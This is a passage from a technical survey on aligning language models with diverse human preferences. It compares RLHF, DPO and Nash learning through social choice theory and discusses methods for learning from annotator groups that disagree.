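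RLHF has no such guarantee. Without a KL limit, it selects the answer with the highest Borda score. The proof has to use the inequality twice, which squares the bound. The table gives the results for large $\gamma$.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, with one comparison per person | About $\gamma/2$ | About $\gamma/2$ |
| Nash learning | About $\gamma/2$ | About $\gamma/2$ |
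| RLHF and DPO | Between about $\gamma$ and about $\gamma^2/4$ | Can grow exponentially with $\gamma$, or without bound |

At $\gamma = 4.6$ and with no KL limit, RLHF's distortion is somewhere between 2.3 and 5.5.

A small version of the exponential case shows what goes wrong. Suppose 95% of people value C at 1, A at 0.2 and B at 0, while the other 5% value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. At $\gamma = 4.6$, A beats B 68% of the time. But B beats C 5.9% of the time, while A beats C only 4.8% of the time, because the minority strongly prefers B. If C is a hundred times as common in the data as A or B, almost every comparison involves C, so the reward model scores B above A.

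This would do no harm if the policy could answer C. But suppose the reference policy mostly answers A or B, and C is so rare that the KL limit keeps it rare. RLHF then moves towards B, which gives an average utility of 0.05, when A would have given 0.19. At $\gamma = 10$, a similar example produces a ratio of 500 to 1.

The example depends on an answer that dominates the data but is almost absent from the reference policy. Developers avoid that mismatch when they sample pairs from the model they will train, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's distortion can be in that case. The unbounded distortion result requires pairs whose two answers aren't drawn independently. Chatbot Arena's leaderboard may be closer to that condition, because it fits the same kind of scores and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

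DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because the analysis assumes the ideal conditions described earlier, under which the two methods share an optimum. The bounds therefore distinguish score-based methods from those that use pairwise win rates. A developer can't use them to choose between DPO and RLHF, which differ only when those conditions fail.

### When the model gives more than one answer

A method could satisfy people well on average and still give everyone the same reply. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that, if there are no exact ties and the KL penalty is negligible, a Nash policy mixes several answers exactly when there is no Condorcet winner.

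An opponent can exploit a policy that always gives one answer if another answer beats it, so only a Condorcet winner is safe on its own. A mixture of two answers is not safe either, because it loses to whichever of the two beats the other. A mixed Nash policy must therefore contain at least three answers.

| Population | Fully optimised RLHF | Nash policy |
|---|---|---|
| Scores explain every win rate | The highest-scoring answer | The same answer |
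| There is a Condorcet winner, but scores don't explain the win rates | One answer, possibly a different one | The Condorcet winner |
| No Condorcet winner | One answer, unless the top scores tie | At least three answers |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, by asking for its favourite colour. They drew 2,048 comparisons from invented populations and trained one policy with PPO on a reward model and another with SPO, the self-play method. When the population's preferences formed an even cycle, the SPO policy gave each colour about a third of the time. The PPO policy always gave the same arbitrary colour, green in that run. In the earlier example, where a majority preferred blue, the PPO policy chose red and the SPO policy chose blue.

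These experiments confirm the theory in a very easy setting. There was one prompt with three one-word answers, and SPO took the win rates directly from the dataset, so it didn't depend on a learned preference model. The researchers also spread a tenth of each SPO batch evenly over the three colours.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* then argues that mixing should be normal. It proves that the probability that a panel of three labellers has a Condorcet winner falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of answers, and that larger panels bring the rate closer to $1/n$. Like the paper's theorem about cycles, this result comes from the small size of the panels rather than lasting differences in taste, so it isn't evidence that the policy preserves a minority's preferences.

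### Which voting rules the policies follow

Voting theorists have studied the Nash policy, or maximal lottery, since the 1960s. Maura-Rivero and colleagues list the properties that a language model would inherit from it. Besides always choosing a Condorcet winner, they include:

- **Near-copies.** If someone adds a close copy of A to an even cycle of A, B and C, the two versions share A's third and the others keep theirs. Reward-model scores can shift when the same thing happens.
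- **Participation.** Nobody gets a worse result by taking part than by staying away.

Maximal lotteries also avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem. In 2020, Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt let the rule rank lotteries over options rather than single options. They proved that, under some technical assumptions, exactly one such rule treats everyone equally, respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant alternatives, and that its top choice is the maximal lottery. Their theorem assumes that people compare two lotteries by which is more likely to give them the better answer. That assumption excludes anyone who would accept a likely small loss for a small chance of a large gain, so the theorem doesn't cover strength of preference, which distortion takes into account.

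#### Staying within the best set

A model can word an answer in so many ways that there may be no Condorcet winner. Voting theorists have a weaker standard, which is to choose from the Smith set, the smallest set of answers that each beat every answer outside it. If A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D, the Smith set is A, B and C. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the example of summarising the French Revolution, where there may be no summary that beats all others, but a group of good ones could beat everything else.

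A Nash policy gives only answers from the Smith set, but it may leave some of them out. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* constructs a Smith set of four answers in which the Nash policy gives three of them with probability one third each and never gives the fourth.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how far one can change the game before these properties fail. They replace the win rate $t$ with a payoff $\Psi(t)$. The game still finds every Condorcet winner if and only if $\Psi(t)$ is at least $\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for majorities and below it for minorities. To stay within the Smith set, a payoff that is continuous at one half must also satisfy

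$$\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\,\Psi(\tfrac12),$$

so that winning by some margin gains exactly as much as losing by that margin costs. Both the plain win rate and the log-odds qualify.

This matters in practice because a learned preference model is a distorted version of the true win rates. If the distortion takes the form of such a payoff, the game will still find the Condorcet winner even if the model's estimate of every majority's size is wrong, as long as the model gives the right winner for each pair. The Smith set guarantee also requires the model's probabilities for "A beats B" and "B beats A" to add up to 1. Networks that process both answers as one text, including some used for Nash learning, often break this rule because of the order effects described earlier.

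#### Matching people's shares

One might want the model to give each answer in proportion to its support. If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, it would answer A 51% of the time. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the natural generalisation to more than two answers gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$.

Shi and colleagues prove that no game of this kind can guarantee such a policy as its only solution if the payoff is a smooth function of the preference between the two answers and doesn't depend on the number of possible answers. A payoff that uses this number would work, but for a language model the number is unknown and enormous.

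When $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives every response equal probability, RLHF's best policy matches the population's preference shares exactly, and so does DPO's under ideal conditions. Real reference policies are far from uniform. Reward-based training has an advantage in this case, because a 2024 method, preference-matching RLHF, changes the objective to remove the reference policy's influence.

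Even when a Nash policy mixes answers, its proportions don't match the sizes of the groups in the population. In the earlier cycle with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, it gives their favourite answers 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, so the second-largest group sees its first choice least often.

### Objections to the game-based guarantees

People may reasonably object to a model that answers the same question differently by chance. Two users who ask whether to rent or buy a home could get opposite advice for reasons unrelated to their circumstances. Defenders can reply that language models already sample their answers, and that a Nash policy randomises only when every answer loses to some other answer. On a factual question where most people recognise the right answer, it always gives that answer. RLHF is also arbitrary when preferences form an even cycle, since it picks one answer by accident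 and gives it to everyone. A developer could fix the random draw for each user, so that asking again produces the same reply, but different users would still get different advice by chance.

Another objection to the distortion bounds is that they describe populations chosen to make a method fail. In an ordinary population, the method with the worse guarantee may do better. Suppose people in the colour example value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their last at 0. At $\gamma = 4.6$, blue is still the Condorcet winner, so Nash learning chooses it and gets an average utility of 0.6, while RLHF chooses red and gets 0.7.

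Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a bound that depends on how much people disagree. Let $R$ be the average utility people would get from their own favourite answers, minus the average they get from the best single policy. The Nash policy's average utility is at most $(D(\gamma) - 1)\,R$ below that of the best single policy. If people's favourites would give an average of 0.9 and the best single policy gives 0.8, the loss at $\gamma = 4.6$ is at most about 0.13, so distortion is at most about 1.2 instead of 2.3. If everyone shares a favourite, $R = 0$ and the Nash policy loses nothing. Brodkey and colleagues also simulated choices from people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning's distortion averaged 1.28 in whichever group fared worst, which is not severe, but choosing among four coffees is very different from choosing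 among free-text answers.

The most serious objection is that, with two possible answers and no KL penalty, everyone sees only the majority's answer, even if just 51% of people prefer it. RLHF has the same result when fully optimised, so in both methods only the penalty protects the minority. With equal starting probabilities, $\beta = 0.1$ and a 51% majority, the model gives the majority's answer 52% of the time in the penalised game and 60% under RLHF. But at the values of $\beta$ that Munos and colleagues chose for each method, these rates are 78% and 69%.

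With more than two answers, RLHF's Borda ranking gives a minority some protection from answers it dislikes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that Borda ranks broadly acceptable answers higher and polarising ones lower. The usual criticism is that it favours bland answers.

A random dictatorship would protect minorities more directly. It picks a person at random and gives that person's favourite answer, so a 51–49 split in preferences produces a 51–49 split in answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule under which nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already resembles a random dictatorship in which the voters are the people who wrote its training text, and those who wrote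 more have more weight. But the rule considers only first choices, so it can give an answer that almost everyone else hates.

All these rules produce one policy for the whole population, and the guarantee for Nash learning covers only the average over everyone. Brodkey and colleagues describe two groups of equal size, each of which values a different one of two answers at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats both groups the same, random or not, has an average utility of one half, whereas a policy that can depend on the user's group can reach 1.

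## Learning from groups that disagree

A single policy can't fully satisfy two groups that want different answers, so developers might try to find out what each group wants. Preference records usually don't identify the annotator, so whether developers can recover the groups depends on how they collect the comparisons.

### What anonymous pairs can reveal

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example of two populations that rank answers differently but produce the same pairwise votes. In one, a third of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, A, C, and a third in the order C, A, B. In the other, two thirds rank them A, B, C and one third rank them C, B, A.

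| | Three groups | Two opposed groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 67% | 67% |
| Prefer A to C | 67% | 67% |
| Prefer B to C | 67% | 67% |
| Rank A first | 33% | 67% |
| Rank B first | 33% | 0% |
| Rank C first | 33% | 33% |

More pairwise labels can't distinguish the two populations, because both give the same percentages on every pair. Three answers have six possible rankings, and it takes five numbers to specify the share of people who hold each one, but the pairs supply only three. Asking people to pick the best of the three answers would distinguish the populations, since B gets a third of the choices in one and none in the other.

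Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a similar result for people whose choices are partly random. They assume that each person scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, such as length and accuracy, and that people differ in their weights. Suppose half the population has weights $w$ and the other half has $-w$, so each half likes what the other dislikes. If the two answers' scores differ by $g$ for one half, the share of people who choose the first answer is

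$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(g) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-g) = \tfrac12.$$

If half of people have weights $w$ and half have $-w$, the votes on every pair split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. Opposing votes also partly cancel when the groups differ in size, so the vote shares don't reveal the groups. If 60% of people have weights $w$ and 40% have $-w$, the votes are the same as if 20% had weights $w$ and 80% were indifferent, or as if everyone had weights $w$ and 40% of the labels were flipped at random.

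A choice among three answers carries more information than a choice between two. Suppose half of the people score three answers 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them the opposite way. The middle answer then gets only 12% of the choices, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem from econometrics, which shows that one such choice per person is enough to determine the whole distribution of weights if the number of people is unlimited. The theorem requires that the answers vary enough in every feature, that the answers a person sees do not depend on their tastes, and that extreme tastes are rare.

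They conclude that pairs are insufficient however large the dataset is. That is true if the population could have any distribution of tastes, but a few distinct groups are sometimes recoverable. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, cites a proof that pairs identify a mixture of two Bradley–Terry groups in all but exceptional cases if there are at least five answers and people compare every pair. Counting the unknowns suggests why five answers are needed. For $n$ answers, the unknowns are $2(n-1)$ score gaps and one group share. Five answers give nine unknowns and ten pairwise percentages, while four give seven unknowns and only six percentages. Groups with exactly opposite tastes are among the exceptions, and groups with nearly opposite tastes would take a great many labels to separate.

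### Sorting annotators into groups

If a dataset records which labels came from the same person, developers can look for groups directly. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with EM-DPO, which combines DPO with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for data from a mixture of unknown groups. They choose a number of groups $K$, make a copy of the reference policy for each, and alternate between two steps:

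1. **Assign people to groups.** For annotator $i$ and group $k$, calculate

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of } i)}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j \text{ of } i)},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the group's estimated share of the population and $P_k$ is the probability that its policy's implicit rewards give to a choice.

2. **Train the policies.** Update each group's share to the average of its $\gamma_{ik}$, then train its policy with DPO, weighting each person's labels by $\gamma_{ik}$.

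Suppose annotators are split equally between two groups, and the first group's policy gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 while the second group's gives 0.4. The probability that the annotator belongs to the first group is 64% after one choice and 84% after three.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the theory with simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person chose only once, picking the phrase that suited them best from either two or three. The table shows, for each personality, how often the trained policy that suited it best ranked test pairs correctly.

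| Method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with known groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

Using choices among three answers improved the results for the opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but they were still far below the results with known groups. Part of the gain may have come from having more information per person, since a choice among three answers contains two pairwise results.

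The other test of EM-DPO used opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to simulate 1,500 people, who each answered 32 questions. EM-DPO averaged 73.5% across the four countries and ordinary DPO averaged 73.0%. Even when the groups were known, the average was only 74.0%, so separating the countries could help only slightly on this measure. EM-DPO produced larger gaps between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers, but that could reflect more training.

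Developers who don't know which group a user belongs to need one policy for everyone. Chidambaram and colleagues train this policy to minimise the largest regret of any group, where regret is the reward a group loses by not having its own best policy. In the opinion test, the worst-served group's regret was 1.73 with this method, compared with 3.18 with ordinary DPO.

### Which reward should a shared policy maximise?

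There are many ways to combine the groups' rewards into one. Comparisons reveal only the gaps between a group's rewards, so adding a constant to all of them changes none of the group's choices and shouldn't change which answer is best for the population. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards meet this requirement. If every person counts equally, the weighted sum is the average reward.

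Maximising the reward of the worst-off group has a flaw: adding a constant to one group's rewards can change which option wins, even though it changes nobody's preferences. Suppose one group gives A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 0 and 3. The lower reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, so B wins. If we add 10 to both of the second group's rewards, the lower reward becomes 2 for A and 1 for B, so A wins. Regret avoids this problem because it is the difference between two of a group's rewards, so the constant cancels.

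Ordinary DPO doesn't maximise the average reward either. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, three equally large groups judge summaries:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks it first. With equal starting probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO gives it a probability of 36%, while the policy that best trades off the average reward against the KL penalty gives it 2%.

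#### Two labels from the same person

Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous pairs can't determine the ranking by average reward, but a little information about annotators allows a better approximation. Let $\bar g$ be the average reward gap between two answers and $V$ its variance across people. Then the share of people who choose the first answer is approximately

$$\sigma(\bar g) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar g)\,V.$$

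DPO in effect leaves out the second term. To estimate $V$, developers need to know how often one person would choose the same answer if asked twice. Two labels from the same person agree half the time if everyone is indifferent, but they always agree if half the people always choose A and the other half always choose B. Nobody has to answer a question twice, because a model can learn the pattern from different pairs labelled by the same person.

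In a small simulation with 40 possible answers, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between three groups, while the corrected version favoured the answers with the highest average reward. Making the correction stronger than its theoretical value helped further. This may be because the estimate of $V$ is too low when people differ a lot. For example, if two equal groups have gaps of 2 and −2, the formula gives 2.3, but the true variance is 4. Shirali and colleagues didn't test the correction on a language model.

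#### When every group labels every pair

With a label from each of $m$ groups on every pair, DPO can learn the average reward exactly. The method is to keep only the pairs on which all the groups agree. If the reward gap is $g_u$ for group $u$, the odds that a unanimous vote favours the first answer are

$$\prod_{u} \frac{\sigma(g_u)}{\sigma(-g_u)} = e^{\sum_u g_u} = e^{m \bar g}.$$

The log-odds are therefore $m$ times the average gap, and DPO can fit them if the implicit reward gap in its loss is multiplied by $m$. Suppose the gaps are 3 for one group and −1 for another, so the average is 1. The two groups agree on the first answer 25.6% of the time and on the second 3.5% of the time, which gives odds of $e^2$. Ordinary DPO would pool all the labels, 61% of which favour the first answer, and fit a gap of only 0.45.

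The method discards every pair without a unanimous vote, which is 71% of the pairs in this example. If ten groups chose at random, only about one pair in 500 would be unanimous. The method also relies on people sometimes choosing the answer they like less. If one group always chose A and another always chose B, there would be no unanimous votes to learn from.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, any direct loss that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair on which the groups disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the two answers only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give them. Those probabilities can express the average reward gap between the answers, but the chance that the groups split in a particular way also depends on each group's own gap.

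Reward modelling doesn't have this limitation. Developers can fit one reward model per group using all of that group's labels, and then average the scores. They can then relabel the dataset with the average scores and run DPO on it, so they don't need reinforcement learning. Reward models therefore help when groups disagree, because they separate learning what each group wants from deciding how to combine those preferences. The drawback is that developers have to train and store a reward model for every group.

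Shirali and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on simulated labels from three groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. They measured how often each method ranked test pairs in the same order as the average reward.

| Training labels | Reward model | DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| One random group per pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous votes | 93.9% | 71.7% |

Unanimous labels improved both methods equally, but the difference between the methods was five times as large as that improvement. Length is easy for a reward model to score, so the difference may be smaller for subtler preferences. The experiment doesn't measure the harm from discarding data, because the researchers redrew the simulated votes on each pair until the groups agreed.

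### Reward models for a mixed population

Earlier work had changed the reward model to allow for disagreement. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who made the choice or which criterion they used. Their reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number, and a wide range is a sign of hidden context.

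They trained the reward model on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without indicating which criterion each had used. The model detected the conflict between the two. Lowering the score of answers that had a wide range of possible scores also made the model much less likely to favour answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

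That penalty could do harm when the disagreement comes from groups with different needs. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants, most of whom have high incomes and don't want to read about a grant for poorer students. Ordinary training would make the assistant mention the grant less. Penalising answers that divide people could make this worse, because a few users would find the information very valuable and the rest don't want it.

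Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit several reward models with an EM algorithm and then train one policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. They reported good results with GPT-2 and a 7-billion-parameter model. Later work found that the objective depends on arbitrary constants, as the example above showed. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

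*The Sign Estimator* tested the same EM algorithm on 200 simulated people, built from real people's survey answers. Each annotator labelled five pairs. Fitting two groups worked better than fitting one reward model, but three or five groups worked less well than two, perhaps because each group had too few labels. A simpler method that didn't use the annotators' identities did best. It fits one reward model but scores the model's prediction of each label only as right or wrong, so it penalises a confident mistake no more than a narrow one. In the paper's main test, it lowered the share of pairs ranked against the average reward from about 12% to 8%.

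The simpler method recovers the ranking by average reward if tastes are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority then always prefers the answer with the higher average. The proof that anonymous pairs are insufficient still holds, since this symmetry is an extra assumption. The assumption fails when a minority cares much more than the majority, as in the previous section's distortion example.

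In 2024, Sriyash Poddar and colleagues replaced groups with a latent variable for each user, a short list of numbers that a network infers from a few of that user's comparisons. The reward model takes these numbers as input along with the answer, so one reward model can represent a continuous range of preferences. The method still needs several comparisons from every user.

### Estimating group sizes from pairs

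Kim and colleagues try to give each answer a probability close to the share of people who rank it first, without any information about annotators. Pairs can't determine those shares, but they do limit them. Everyone who ranks an answer first votes for it in every comparison, so its share of first choices can't exceed its lowest win rate,

$$u_i = \min_{j \neq i} P(y_i \succ y_j).$$

The method gives each answer a probability proportional to this limit. In the example at the start of this section, the limits are 67% for A and 33% each for B and C, so the policy gives A a probability of 50% and B and C 25% each. Whichever population is real, every answer's probability is at least three quarters of its share of first choices.

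The method can do much better than this. For the earlier cycle among groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, the limits are exactly those percentages, so each group's favourite appears in proportion to the group's size, unlike under the Nash policy.

The guarantee weakens as the number of answers grows. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairs can guarantee every answer more than $2/M$ of its share, where $M$ is the number of answers. Near-copies are another problem for text. If we add a copy of A to the same cycle, each version has a limit of 45%, and together they receive 62% of the probability instead of 45%.

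To measure proportionality, Kim and colleagues divided each answer's probability by its share of first choices and took the lowest ratio as the score. In a test with 20 films, RLHF and Nash learning both scored 0 because they concentrated on too few films, while the new method scored 0.49. But the new method's choices won 60% of comparisons with a random film, compared with 77% to 78% for the other two. Kim and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model for people who wanted different styles of answer. The new method scored 0.50 and DPO scored 0.38, with similar win rates. In a similar test with different levels of expertise, the new method scored 0.14 and DPO scored 0.13.

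### Offering users a choice

A model could also write several answers and let the user pick one. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how often a user will like at least one of $k$ answers better than a rival model's single answer. They prove that the best possible guarantee is

$$\frac{k}{k+1},$$

which is 50% for one answer, 67% for two and 90% for nine.

To reach it, they imagine a game in which $k+1$ players each write one answer and the user picks a favourite. If all players use the same policy, each wins $1/(k+1)$ of the time. At equilibrium, no rival can win more often than this against $k$ answers from the policy, so the user prefers one of those $k$ answers at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time. Sampling repeatedly from a Nash policy gives no such guarantee, because when there is a Condorcet winner every sample is the same answer.

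The table compares the options for two equal groups that each want a different answer.

| What users get | How many get their favourite | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| One answer for everyone | 50% | Ordinary pairs |
| A model for each group | 100%, or 80% if one user in five gets the wrong model | Data that reveal the groups, and each user's group |
| Two answers drawn at random | 75% | Users willing to read both |

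Offering users a choice between two responses requires no information about them. But it doubles the reading, and it is less useful when the model acts on someone's behalf instead of writing to them. Having a model for each group serves people better if the system identifies each user's group correctly. Shirali and colleagues note that a shared policy may still be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

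The methods also differ in how much they reveal about people. Methods that use two labels from each person need only a temporary code to link the labels. EM-DPO works best with many linked labels from each annotator, and a long enough list of choices could reveal someone's politics or religion even without a name. Asking annotators to choose among three answers instead of two removes the need for linking but gives them 50% more to read. Serving each group its own model raises another privacy problem, because developers then have to infer the preferences of ordinary users as well as paid annotators.
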